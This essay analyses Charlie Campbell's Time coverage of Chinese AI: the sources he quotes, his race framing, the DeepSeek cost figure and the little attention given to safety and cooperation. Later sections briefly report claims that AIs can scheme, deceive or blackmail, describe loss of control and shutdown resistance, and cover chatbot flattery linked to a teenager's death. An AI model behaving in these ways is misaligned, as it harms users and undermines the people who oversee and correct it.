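# How Charlie Campbell's Time articles framed the US-China AI race against safety

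## Campbell's articles on Chinese AI and the people quoted in them

Charlie Campbell, an editor at large at the American news magazine *Time*, has written about artificial intelligence (AI) in China since at least 2018. Over those years, the US and Chinese governments came to treat AI as a source of economic and military power, and much of the press began to describe the two countries as rivals in an AI race. In December 2025, Campbell co-wrote the story naming the "Architects of AI" *Time*'s Person of the Year. In January 2026, he wrote a prominent feature about the rivalry and how China caught up.

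Framing is the choice of what a story is about, which facts come first, who is quoted and what counts as the outcome. Race framing presents AI development as a contest that one country can win and the other lose. A report on a new Chinese chatbot could lead with its rank against American models or with the harm it might help someone do, and both versions could be factually accurate. The choice of who is quoted is the easiest to check, because anyone can count the names.

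Campbell came to AI as a foreign correspondent. According to the World Economic Forum's profile *Charlie Campbell*, he joined *Time* in Hong Kong in 2013 after working for The Irrawaddy, a news organisation run by Burmese exiles. World Media Group's *Charlie Campbell* lists later postings in Beijing and in Shanghai, where he was East Asia bureau chief. By 2024 he was a senior correspondent in Singapore covering business, technology and geopolitics. The biography he supplied that year to the Milken Institute, an economic think tank, mentions interviews with more than a dozen world leaders and "countless Fortune Global 500 CEOs". That background partly explains whom he quotes in his AI stories.

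### The articles

The earliest article is a profile of Robin Li, co-founder of the Chinese search company Baidu. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, dates it to 18 January 2018. Yao (2018) reported in *Time Asia cover labels Baidu's Li 'The Innovator'* that it was the cover story of *Time*'s Asia edition, and Milestone Magazine (2019) credits the interview to Campbell. He next went to the hills of Guizhou province to report *‘AI Farms’ Are at the Forefront of China's Global Ambitions*, about the young people who label images to train AI systems. In 2025 he wrote *Liang Wenfeng*, a one-paragraph entry on the founder of the AI company DeepSeek for the Time 100, the magazine's annual list of influential people.

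Three pieces then appeared within seven weeks. Campbell, Andrew R. Chow and Billy Perrigo wrote *The Architects of AI Are TIME's 2025 Person of the Year* (2025). Campbell then published a question-and-answer interview with Li (2026) and, two days later, *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future* (2026). His cover story on the robot maker Unitree, *The Robots Cometh* (2026), followed in July.

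| Date | Article | Form | Writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 January 2018 | *Baidu's Robin Li Is Helping China Win the 21st Century* | Cover profile, Asia edition | Campbell |
| February 2019 | *‘AI Farms’* | Report from Guizhou | Campbell, with video by Zhang Chi |
| April 2025 | *Liang Wenfeng* | Time 100 entry | Campbell |
| 11 December 2025 | *The Architects of AI* | Person of the Year story | Campbell, Chow and Perrigo, with reporting by five others |
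| 25 January 2026 | Interview with Robin Li | Question and answer | Campbell |
| 27 January 2026 | *How China Caught Up on AI* | Feature | Campbell, with reporting by Perrigo |
| 23 July 2026 | *The Robots Cometh* | Cover story | Campbell |

The titles are weak evidence of what Campbell thinks, because editors often write them. The Unitree story was titled *The Robots Cometh*, but its cover title was "The Big Robot Moment" (TechNode, 2026).

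### DeepSeek and the chip limits

The 2025 and 2026 articles repeatedly return to the release of R1 in January 2025 by DeepSeek, then an obscure startup. R1 is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It was a "reasoning" model, meaning that it worked through a problem in writing before it answered, a method that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had found not long before. DeepSeek said it had matched American models with fewer and less advanced chips. Investors were alarmed, and Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, lost $600 billion in market value, the largest fall for a single company in US stock-market history.

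Campbell grew more careful about the chip claim over time. In the Time 100 entry, he stated as fact that DeepSeek had used a fraction of the usual Nvidia chips. In the January 2026 feature, he described the company as "purporting" to have done so and called its claims "hotly contested". He was less careful about cost. In both the feature and a question to Li, he took it as given that DeepSeek built another model, V3, for $6 million while Meta spent billions on AI. This compares the cost of one model with a whole company's AI spending.

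The chips mattered because US export controls limit sales to China of advanced chips and the tools to make them. If a Chinese firm could build a leading model with fewer or weaker chips, the controls were delaying China less than their supporters hoped. The rules were also changing while Campbell and his colleagues reported. Their Person of the Year story describes President Trump loosening the strictest Biden-era controls, then China banning Nvidia chips after the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of a more powerful chip, the H200, with the US government taking 25%. By late January, according to a Reuters report that Campbell cites in the feature, Beijing was blocking H200 imports, presumably to help domestic makers such as Huawei.

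### Who speaks in the January 2026 feature

Nine people speak to *Time* in the feature. Campbell uses the phrase "tells TIME" for five of them: He Xiaopeng, Yan Junjie, Peng Zhihui, Zhu Song-chun and a former officer of the People's Liberation Army, China's military. Li's words come from the separately published interview, and Jensen Huang's almost certainly come from *Time*'s Person of the Year interview with him, which the feature links to. For James Peng and Jeffrey Ding, Campbell writes "says" and credits no other outlet, which in a magazine normally means an interview.

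The third column below counts the paragraphs that quote each person directly. The last column is an inference from each speaker's position, based mostly on details in the feature.

| Speaker | Position | Paragraphs | What the speaker stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu Song-chun | AI professor in Beijing, head of the state-sponsored BigAI institute | 6 | Money and partners for his alternative to language models |
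| Yan Junjie | CEO of MiniMax, which makes AI models | 3 | Customers abroad, at about a tenth of OpenAI's price |
| He Xiaopeng | Founder and CEO of XPeng, which makes electric cars and robots | 2 | Buyers for a humanoid robot and a flying vehicle |
| Robin Li | Founder and CEO of Baidu | 2 | Sales of Baidu's chips and robotaxi rides, and access to Nvidia's best chips |
| Peng Zhihui | Co-founder of AgiBot, which makes humanoid robots | 2 | Orders, with shipments meant to grow tenfold |
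| Jensen Huang | CEO of Nvidia | 2 | Looser limits on selling chips to China |
| James Peng | CEO of Pony.ai, which runs robotaxis | 1 | Approval from regulators abroad |
| Jeffrey Ding | Academic, author of a book on technology and great powers | 1 | Attention for the book's argument |
| Former Chinese officer | Unnamed | 1 | Impossible to judge |

Company heads fill twelve of the twenty paragraphs and Zhu fills six. That leaves two for everyone else.

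Zhu too has something to promote, although he at first appears to be the independent expert. He earned a doctorate at Harvard, spent a decade on AI work for the Pentagon and the US National Science Foundation, and returned to China in 2020. He argues that language models will never reach true intelligence, and that TongTong, a character his institute built to live in a virtual city, learns more like a person. Campbell attributes to Zhu the claim that TongTong reasons like a six-year-old, but in the same sentence he writes in his own voice that it "has already proved more intuitive" than its rivals. Campbell quotes no outside researcher on that point, and he should have.

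Ding is the only named speaker with neither a product nor a research programme to promote. He studies diffusion, the spread of a technology through ordinary firms, factories and services. He is also the only expert in the feature who expresses caution about its thesis, saying in a single paragraph of the long article that the US is "very well positioned".

Campbell takes other quotations from speeches, public remarks and the press:

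- Liang, who told Chinese media that his staff were all local, a useful boast for a company that is hiring.
- Brian Chesky, chief executive of Airbnb, and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who praised Chinese models as cheap. Both were customers, with costs to cut.
- The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who warned that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could be imminent, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, on "reunification" with the island. Each was arguing his own government's case.
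- Amnesty International, which contributes two words, "dystopian hellscape", on the repression of Muslims in China. Campaigning on such abuses is its purpose, and it is the only human-rights voice in the piece.

### Who speaks in the Person of the Year story

The December 2025 story quotes many more people. Three writers share the byline, so nobody outside *Time* can tell who chose which source. The main text quotes 22 people without crediting another outlet, and the photo captions quote two more in the same way. Eleven of the 22 run or help run technology businesses, including Huang, Masayoshi Son of the investment group SoftBank and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

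Several of the others had causes of their own. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, defends the urgency behind it, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright plays down the environmental cost of data centres. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, is a main figure in the DeepSeek passage, though the writers never quote him directly. Senator Josh Hawley was promoting a bill to ban minors from using chatbots. Paul Kedrosky, an investor and MIT research fellow, warns of a financial bubble, but it is unclear whether he had a financial stake in one. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, was trying to turn conservatives against Trump's alliance with the technology companies. He comes closer to being a safety campaigner than anyone else in either article. The quotations from Trump, Lutnick and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, come from public statements.

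The story also includes people affected by AI. A jam maker in San Diego saves time with it, and a lonely man in Indiana talks to it for hours. Matthew Raine describes the death of his 16-year-old son Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT and whose parents are suing OpenAI. All of these people live in the US. The Chinese people who speak in the story are Li, Yan, He and Peng Zhihui, who all head companies and reappear in the January feature. Peng, who makes robots that would take Chinese factory workers' jobs, explains that young people do not want those jobs.

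*Time* disclosed three business ties in this story, each where the company comes up. OpenAI has a licensing and technology agreement with *Time* that gives it access to the magazine's archives. Amazon has a content licensing partnership with the magazine. Salesforce, whose chief executive Marc Benioff owns *Time*, is an investor in Anthropic, an American AI company. The OpenAI deal doesn't seem to have softened the coverage, since the passage on Adam Raine is about as damaging to OpenAI as anything in the story. The January feature has no such disclosure, although Campbell compares MiniMax's prices with OpenAI's in it.

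### What the access gave, and who is missing

Campbell's articles benefit from a closeness to the people who run Chinese AI companies that few Western magazines get. The Person of the Year story describes about 100 AgiBot robots near Shanghai Disneyland practising shelf-stacking and tea-pouring for 17 hours a day, in premises the city provides free. In the feature, Zhu says he was driven out of the University of California by a US government programme that investigated Chinese-American academics for alleged espionage. Li, who has chips of his own to sell, told Campbell that China was "probably two, three generations behind" the US in AI chips.

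The founders also benefited from the coverage. After the 2018 cover, Pandaily's *Robin Li* (2018) reported that the picture spread quickly on Chinese social media, and gave Baidu's public relations team part of the credit for getting Li on the cover. The Unitree story was the first international interview with the company's founder, Wang Xingxing. It appeared four weeks before Unitree's stock-market debut, which Tang and Huang, researchers at the Chinese business magazine Caijing, date to 19 August 2026. The Shanghai Stock Exchange, where the company was about to list, posted China Daily's *Unitree Robotics founder featured in TIME magazine* (2026) on its English website. *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from ‘ChatGPT moment’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the shares rose 460%. A company about to sell shares has good reason to welcome a Time cover,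 though nothing suggests that this one caused the rise.

Chinese founders also have reason to be polite about their government. AgiBot pays no rent or tax on its Shanghai premises. Li told Campbell in 2018, in remarks Milestone Magazine reprinted, that Baidu blocks whatever the state deems illegal: "That's our way of doing business here." When these founders praise Beijing's support or its regulators, readers also need to hear from someone freer to speak, but Campbell rarely quotes such a person in the January feature. He quotes no AI safety researcher from either country in it, and he does not interview a Chinese regulator, a factory worker, a robotaxi passenger or anyone who has lived under the surveillance he mentions.

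He also leaves out the policy specialists who want Washington and Beijing to talk. Later in the year, in September 2026, *Time* ran *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, an opinion piece in which Julian Gewirtz and Matt Sheehan argue that the two governments have plenty to discuss even if neither will slow down.

Campbell chose his subjects differently in an earlier article, *‘AI Farms’*. It centres on Yin You, a 20-year-old student who earned about $450 a month clicking on pictures of buses and pedestrians, and who once tagged 14,000 cars in a single shift. Another worker told Campbell that her job was to bury criticism of the firm's clients under cheerful comments. The article also quotes Yin's managers and Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who explains how the Communist Party uses AI to guide public opinion.

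## The case that the articles tell a race story, and the case against

*‘AI Farms’*, Campbell's 2019 article for TIME, is mostly about ordinary workers, but it opens in the language of war. Campbell calls Yin You a "foot soldier" in China's rise to superpower status. A few paragraphs later he quotes Russian President Vladimir Putin's 2017 statement that whoever leads in AI "will become ruler of the world".

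Lines like these support the reading that Campbell presents AI as a contest that either China or the US will win. In other passages, he suggests that the two countries want different things from AI and so are barely in the same contest.

### Evidence for a race story

The 2018 profile of Robin Li has the bluntest wording, but only in its headline, *Baidu's Robin Li Is Helping China Win the 21st Century*. The text, which ChinaFile excerpts, opens in 1992 with Li as a tongue-tied student applying to an American graduate programme.

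The text of the 2019 article is better evidence. Campbell places Yin's firm in the context of Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He reports that Chinese AI start-ups took nearly half of the world's AI start-up funding in 2017, passing the US for the first time. He ends with Yin saying that without workers like him "China cannot grow strong in AI". But midway through, he writes that some experts think China overrates sheer volume of data, and that Silicon Valley still has the best algorithms.

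In the Person of the Year story, Campbell and his two co-authors go further, calling AI "arguably the most consequential tool in great-power competition" since nuclear weapons. They call DeepSeek's release of R1 "Beijing's Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. The phrase "AI race" occurs three times in the main text. Two of those uses are in reports of what other people believed, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan. In the third, the writers themselves say China could gain "an upper hand in the AI race" by supplying AI to farms and factories around the world more cheaply than Western companies do.

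Deseret News (2025), a Utah newspaper, treated *Time*'s package partly as a race story, summarising one part of it under the subheading "AI as a geopolitical arms race". An arms race is the narrower, military version of race framing, in which each side builds because the other does. The main story never uses the phrase, but it mentions nearly $25 billion for Golden Dome, an AI-driven American defence system, and military contracts worth up to $200 million each for four AI companies. Other parts of the Deseret News summary covered lawsuits, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. That mix fairly reflects the original, in which American companies race each other at least as much as they race China.

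The January 2026 feature, *How China Caught Up on AI*, is the best evidence that the articles tell a race story, because Campbell has the only byline and the race language is his own. Campbell (2026) wrote that real-world adoption "may determine the race for AI dominance". He also wrote that Beijing wants to "slip the U.S. technological noose" and hopes to "steal a march on Washington", and that China seeks "an upper hand" even in regulation.

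### Evidence for two different goals

The same feature contains the best passage against reading the articles as a race story. Campbell writes that American policymakers talk about a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task a person can, while China is more interested in spreading AI through ordinary firms and factories. If that is right, the two countries are pursuing different goals, and an American lead in AGI would not mean that China had lost.

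Campbell challenged the race framing more forcefully when he interviewed Li. In *Baidu’s Robin Li on China’s Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*, Campbell (2026) asked whether it was helpful for the US to talk about AI "in terms of an arms race". In a later question about guardrails, he described the US as going full speed to win the "AI race," and added "as they frame it", which suggests that he did not take the race for granted.

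Li replied that the two countries have "very different views", without saying whether the talk was helpful. He said Americans invest hugely in AGI to stay ahead of everyone else, while the Chinese want AI to help them make goods cheaply and efficiently. He was not convinced that one model could be better than anyone at everything.

Some of his other answers weaken the contrast. He said Chinese companies make their models efficient because "we have to", since they cannot get the most advanced chips. He also doubted that Baidu could match what Google and OpenAI spend on training. So the Chinese preference for applications is at least partly a response to American export controls and the larger training budgets of American companies. His hope of solving industrial problems before Americans noticed them also sounds a lot like a race.

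The contrast also oversimplifies the facts. Campbell links the "Manhattan Project" talk to a US Energy Department page whose web address mentions a "nuclear renaissance" and the AI race, but not AGI. In the Person of the Year story, he and his colleagues use the same comparison for the Genesis Mission, a plan to apply AI to science. Most of the American money they describe is private, which makes a wartime government project a poor comparison. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta planned to spend a combined $370 billion on data centres and other AI infrastructure in 2025.

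Jimmy Goodrich, a fellow at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, points out in *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek's Sputnik Moment* (2025) that the Chinese company DeepSeek talks openly about pursuing AGI. Campbell's feature ends at BigAI, Zhu Song-chun's state-sponsored institute, where 300 researchers are working towards AGI. Zhu expects AGI to arrive through AI's gradual spread across industries rather than a sudden breakthrough, so for him pursuing AGI and spreading AI are the same goal.

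### What diffusion does in the January feature

The order of the feature shows how the two ideas fit together. In the first two of its 45 paragraphs, He Xiaopeng cuts open his robot's leg on stage to prove that there is no human inside. The feature then gives China's national scores: more than 5,300 AI companies and six times as many registered generative AI patents as the US. Yan Junjie of MiniMax talks about a "battle", but he means one against big technology companies everywhere, including Chinese ones.

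Campbell introduces the contrast between AGI and diffusion in the eighth paragraph and keeps to it for a while. He describes the AI+ Initiative, under which Beijing wants AI in 90% of the economy by 2030, along with tax breaks for chip research and the free premises that Shanghai gives AgiBot. These could all belong to a story about China's modernisation, with the US in the background.

The change comes in the eighteenth paragraph, where Campbell compares China with the US when it overtook Britain and Germany after the last industrial revolution, and says that adoption may decide the race for dominance. Until China closes its deficit in chips, he says, its ambitions depend on whether it can undercut Western competitors. From here on, he presents diffusion as a way for China to win the race, and China looks better placed to win it this way.

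This is less of a distortion than it may seem. Jeffrey Ding, the academic whom Campbell quotes on diffusion, wrote his book about how the spread of technology makes some powers rise above others, so competition between states was always part of his idea. But Ding's evidence doesn't favour China. Campbell reports that the US has until now far outpaced China at spreading general-purpose technologies (ones, like electricity, that change many industries at once). Ding also uses a race metaphor, a "diffusion marathon", even when he warns against haste.

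The feature has little evidence that China is ahead in adoption. The 90% figure is a target. Campbell calls it grandiose, but his link for it goes to a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, with "why wont work" in its web address. He doesn't mention that doubt. His best example is robotaxis. Baidu's Apollo Go gives 250,000 rides a week, about as many as its American rival, Waymo. With about 1,000 cars in each city, Waymo has a quarter of San Francisco's ride-hailing market and Apollo Go has 1% of Wuhan's. Campbell takes the 1% as a sign of how much Baidu can still grow, but it also means that Waymo has so far changed San Francisco far more than Apollo Go has changed Wuhan.

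### The turn to Taiwan

Just past the halfway point, Campbell moves from commerce to security through the subject of chips. After describing China's attempts to replace Nvidia's products, he notes that Nvidia's chips come mostly from factories in Taiwan, the self-ruled island that China claims. In the same paragraph, he cites the US defence secretary's warning of an invasion and adds, in his own voice, that Beijing is "certainly honing its capabilities with AI at the fore".

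He offers two pieces of evidence. One is the military parade in Beijing in September 2025, where Xi Jinping watched smart tanks, robot dogs and anti-drone lasers go past. The other is a single sentence from the unnamed former Chinese officer, who says AI features "very prominently" in the country's military strategy. Neither is strong, because governments hold parades to impress people, and the officer gives no detail about what any of these systems can do or how China would use them against Taiwan.

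The next paragraph is about money again. Taiwan's role in chipmaking acts as a "silicon shield" because a war would be ruinous for everyone. Bloomberg Economics put the cost at $10 trillion, about a tenth of the world's annual output. The most useful part of the passage is Campbell's question about whether moving chip production to Arizona will weaken that protection.

Campbell then returns to business, writing that Beijing hopes to get ahead of Washington through new AI applications until it can match Taiwan's chips "or forcibly brings the island to heel". His main example is an XPeng vehicle that carries its own two-seat flying machine and sells for about $280,000. This makes a possible invasion and a luxury vehicle part of the same contest. Campbell could have described the vehicle without mentioning Taiwan, so he chose to link them, and that choice is hard to reconcile with the idea that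 he set out to replace the race with something else.

It still isn't an arms-race story in the strict sense. Three of its 45 paragraphs are about Taiwan and the military. Campbell describes no American AI weapons in them and never claims that either country is arming because the other is. The Person of the Year story covers the American side, including Golden Dome and the defence contracts.

### DeepSeek's $6 million

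Campbell's treatment of DeepSeek shows how race framing can distort a fact. He had grown more careful about the company's chips, but near the end of the feature he still offers as "Exhibit A" that DeepSeek built its V3 model for $6 million while Meta spent tens of billions on AI with little to show for it.

The sentence sits in a paragraph about Zhu's low opinion of Silicon Valley, so a reader might attribute the comparison to Zhu. It seems to be Campbell's own, since he had already presented it to Li as a "fact".

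The number comes from DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company counts the hours that its chips spent on the model:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final tuning | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed price for renting one H800, a chip that Nvidia made less powerful so that it could sell it in China. The total therefore estimates only the cost of renting enough chips to train V3 once. DeepSeek says the total excludes earlier research and the trial runs used to test the design. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the 2,048 chips used for the training.

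Those omissions are large. Goodrich says that DeepSeek bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021 and had long been experimenting on its own supercomputer. He cites outside estimates closer to $100 million once engineering and other accumulated costs are included, about 17 times the figure Campbell used. The estimates are rough, and Goodrich doesn't say who made them. He also calls what DeepSeek did "really impressive". But a fair comparison would compare V3's training run with that of one Meta model and exclude Meta's data centres.

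The mistake makes the race more dramatic, because at $6 million DeepSeek looks like a clever outsider that humiliated a wasteful, much larger rival, and American spending and chip limits both look futile. Goodrich drew nearly the opposite lesson. He thought American companies could use DeepSeek's methods on far more chips, and that DeepSeek would need more chips to keep improving. He expected the export controls to hurt China later, because they couldn't affect the chips it already had.

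### Had China caught up?

The headline claims that China has "caught up". Campbell is more careful in the text, where he mentions China's "hardware deficit" and reports Li's view that China is fast catching up on models but is a few years behind on chips. But he goes further when he writes of China's "presumptive position at AI's vanguard".

When the feature came out, China was close behind the US but had not caught up. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many test results into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models had trailed by four to fourteen months. Its data run to about the time of the feature.

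The evidence from later in 2026 is mixed, partly because people measure different things. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with the best American models. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave an even smaller gap in October, though the Chinese state owns the newspaper and benefits from such a figure. The most recent warning that the gap may widen is from Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

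| Date | Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to about January 2026 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | Performance of Chinese and American models | 6%, down from 9% in May |
| October 2026 | China Daily | Top Chinese and American models | About 3% |
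| November 2026 | Ahmed | Chinese models and their competitors | Could reach 9 months |

The percentages and the months can both be right. When all the good models score highly on a test, a few points may separate them even if the weaker one took most of a year to get there. The gap also depends on the test. Most leading Chinese companies release open models, which anyone can download. In *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post covering 17 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can't train for questions they haven't seen.

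Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced in July, comes closest to supporting the claim that China has "caught up". The German broadcaster DW (2026) wrote afterwards that China was behind "by just a few months". But scaling01 (2026) reported in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published. That is impressive for a model people can download, but it still leaves Moonshot behind.

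Recent writing on chips has fewer numbers but mostly supports Goodrich's forecast. Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* blames chip shortages for slowing Chinese companies' work on new models, and finds a large American lead in coding agents that doesn't seem to be closing. Ahmed lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) among the pressures on China's AI companies.

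None of this settles Campbell's main argument that adoption may matter more than having the best model. China could be eight months behind and still use AI in more factories. To test that, he would have needed figures on how many Chinese and American firms use AI and what they gain from it, but the feature has none.

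## How much room safety, regulation and cooperation get

Nobody in the Person of the Year story or the January 2026 feature argues that the US and China should work together to reduce the dangers of AI. In the Person of the Year story, Campbell and his co-authors quote people who want to beat China and people who want more caution. The feature includes almost nobody who wants more caution.

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including accidents, misuse and loss of human control. Cooperation on safety means agreements, talks or shared research between the US and China.

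### Speed and caution in the Person of the Year story

Sriram Krishnan and Dean Ball argue for speed. Krishnan, a former partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had spent a year telling friends, colleagues and podcast listeners that the US had to win the AI race and should clear away rules that slowed its companies. DeepSeek's R1 seemed to prove him right. If DeepSeek could almost catch up in months, the US might lose its lead through any delay, including the delay that regulation causes. Ball calls the release "a wake-up call that we needed". The article then reports that Trump, in his first week back in office, scrapped Biden's more cautious AI policies and announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres. His administration also dropped investigations into technology companies.

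Senator Josh Hawley answers that argument most directly. "Is it worth killing our own children to get a leg up on China?" he asked *Time* after a hearing on the harm chatbots do. The question is powerful but poses a partly false choice. His bill to keep minors off chatbots would hardly slow the training of new models, so the US could pass it and keep competing with China.

The writers also say that multiple polls find Americans want AI developed safely, even if that means slowing down, but they give no figures. They name only one poll, by the Pew Research Center, and cite it on whether AI will make people worse at creative thinking, relationships, hard decisions and solving problems.

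Brendan Steinhauser says Americans are "demanding safeguards", but his quotations are about the consequences politicians will face, not what the safeguards should be. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's DeepMind laboratory, comes closest to discussing the technical problem. He says that controlling advanced AI might turn out to be easier than expected, but that "there's still significant risk". He is also building the technology. The writers quote no independent researcher who studies how people might lose control of it.

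Still, the writers sound uneasy about the race. They write that the risk-averse "are no longer in the driver's seat" and that humanity is going down the highway "all gas no brakes". They end with Trump's joke to Jensen Huang: "I don't know what you're doing here. I hope you're right." But they give the race's supporters a clear argument, while its critics mostly get to express worries.

### What Li said about guardrails

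In a November 2025 interview with Robin Li, Campbell said American interest in safeguards seemed to have disappeared in the rush to win. He asked whether Li found that "reckless" and whether the US should step back and bring in "some proper regulation", as China had.

Li didn't take the invitation to criticise the US. He said there should be guardrails, but that regulators could hardly be expected to understand the technology better than its developers. He said regulators should stay "a half step back", watch how the technology evolves and then write the right rules, and that rules that came ahead of it would be "a speed bump for innovation".

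That view serves his interests, because his models and robotaxis need official permission. It makes more sense for some risks than for others. A city can let a few hundred robotaxis onto its streets, count the crashes and tighten the rules, but waiting to see what happens is a much worse plan if the first serious failure could be irreversible.

Li's answer also weakens Campbell's portrayal of China as the country with proper regulation. Li had just explained that a self-driving car is not allowed in China until a rule permits it, while a company can run robotaxis in Texas or Georgia because no rule forbids them. Regulation half a step behind the technology would therefore be closer to the Texan system than to the Chinese one, where the rule has to come first.

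In the same answer he recalled the 2023 calls in the US for a six-month delay in developing the largest models, and said that "nothing really happened in China". He added that China has regulations guiding new technology, though people there don't talk about them much. Campbell's next question, at least in the edited interview, was about guardrails in the US. He never asked what the Chinese rules required of Baidu's models or whether they had ever stopped a release.

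Campbell's feature, published two days later, includes Li's comments on chips and his remark that he doesn't think about AGI much, but nothing from the exchange about guardrails. Li's name links to the 2018 profile, so readers had no easy way to find the exchange. An editor may have cut it. The omission makes the story simpler, because the feature goes on to present Chinese regulation as a strength.

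### Regulation as a competitive advantage

"Regulation is another area where China is trying to get an upper hand," Campbell writes. He says that American companies may do anything the law doesn't ban, while Chinese companies may do only what their law explicitly allows. The American approach sounds better for business, he writes, but in practice it leads to "a lot of lawsuits and bickering".

His example is the robotaxi. On the American side he lists three retreats:

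- Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020 after a fatal collision.
- Ford gave up its stake in the robotaxi developer Argo AI two years later.
- General Motors paused its Cruise service in 2023, after spending $10 billion on it, when collisions led to the suspension of its California licences.

Against these he sets Baidu's Apollo Go, with more than 17 million completed rides, the most in the world.

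The comparison doesn't show much about regulation. Campbell mentions no lawsuit in any of the three American cases and gives no reason for Ford's decision. California suspended Cruise's licences because of collisions, as a regulator should, so the suspension isn't a sign of a hands-off system. Waymo, which operates under the supposedly worse American approach, gives about as many rides a week as Apollo Go.

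Campbell's most important omission on safety is the crash record of Chinese companies. He reports collisions for American companies and none for Chinese ones, without saying whether Apollo Go has had fewer. Seventeen million rides would be a good safety record if few people were hurt, but the number alone only shows the size of the service. In this passage, Campbell treats crashes mainly as setbacks for the companies.

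The other people who talk about rules in the feature also treat them as a way into a market. He Xiaopeng says of XPeng's flying vehicle that the company "cannot deliver this product without laws and regulations", and he praises the government meetings that produced them. James Peng of Pony.ai looks at how soon a foreign country's rules will be ready. The Person of the Year story, by three writers, says that China "fashioned regulation to accelerate technological development in the shape it wants". That may well be true of robotaxis and flying vehicles, but rules can also protect passengers, patients or people the police are watching, and the feature barely considers that purpose.

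### Which dangers the articles cover

Most of the AI harm Campbell reports is harm that people do with AI or that a faulty product does to its user. Loss of control is a different danger, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. A government that misuses face recognition still controls its software, and a chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager can do terrible damage even though its maker can still switch it off.

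| Danger | Where it comes up | How the writers treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Muslims in Xinjiang | January 2026 feature | One paragraph, within a history of Microsoft's Beijing laboratory |
| Propaganda and censorship | *‘AI Farms’* (2019) | A worker who buries criticism, and an outside expert |
| Weapons | Feature and Person of the Year story | A Chinese parade, American defence contracts |
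| Chatbots and teenagers | Person of the Year story | A long passage on Adam Raine's death and the lawsuits |
| Loss of human control | Person of the Year story | Two sentences near the start, one paragraph near the end |

In the paragraph on surveillance, Campbell reports that former staff of the Microsoft laboratory founded four companies that the US has sanctioned for their part in the repression: SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu Tech and CloudWalk Technology. He then returns to how young Chinese founders are "moving fast and breaking things".

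The chatbot passage examines a danger more thoroughly than any other part of these articles. The writers question OpenAI's head of ChatGPT about the model's habit of flattering users. OpenAI said that only 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and the writers point out that this is about half a million people.

They do nothing similar for loss of control. Near the start, they write that researchers "have found that AIs can scheme, deceive, or blackmail". They add that AI may one day get the better of people, and compare it to "an advanced species" about to take over the planet. They make these extraordinary claims without naming the researchers or describing any experiments, and in the next sentence move on to misinformation and a warning from the Pope.

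Campbell never raises the subject in the January feature, although he had an obvious opportunity. He writes that Zhu Song-chun's TongTong has "her own drives, motivations, and limited autonomy". Zhu wants to move it from its virtual city into the real world and eventually build AGI. He also says that his contacts with governors, ministers and company heads let him "apply our technology quietly", for example in hospitals and factory monitoring systems. Campbell doesn't ask what happens if a machine's drives conflict with its makers' aims, or who checks a system that its inventor introduces quietly into a hospital.

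Campbell does link to one *Time* article on safety, whose web address contains the words "deepseeks hidden ai safety warning". The link is on the phrase "hotly contested", which describes DeepSeek's chip claims. He uses the article to support a point about a hardware dispute and doesn't mention the safety warning.

### What there was to report on cooperation

Campbell could fairly reply that there was little cooperation to write about. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This showed that the two governments could agree on something, though it was a statement, not a treaty, and covered only one use of AI. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, judged that the earlier dialogues on AI had ended in failure.

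The Trump administration then moved further from cooperation. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told agencies to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that discuss AI rules, according to *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, an essay in China Focus, a publication at the University of California San Diego. The essay concludes that the two governments were further apart on AI governance than at any time in the past decade. Campbell and his co-authors mention the plan twice and interview Ball, who helped write it. They describe it as a way to use AI in government and free up private companies, but leave out the part about China and international rules.

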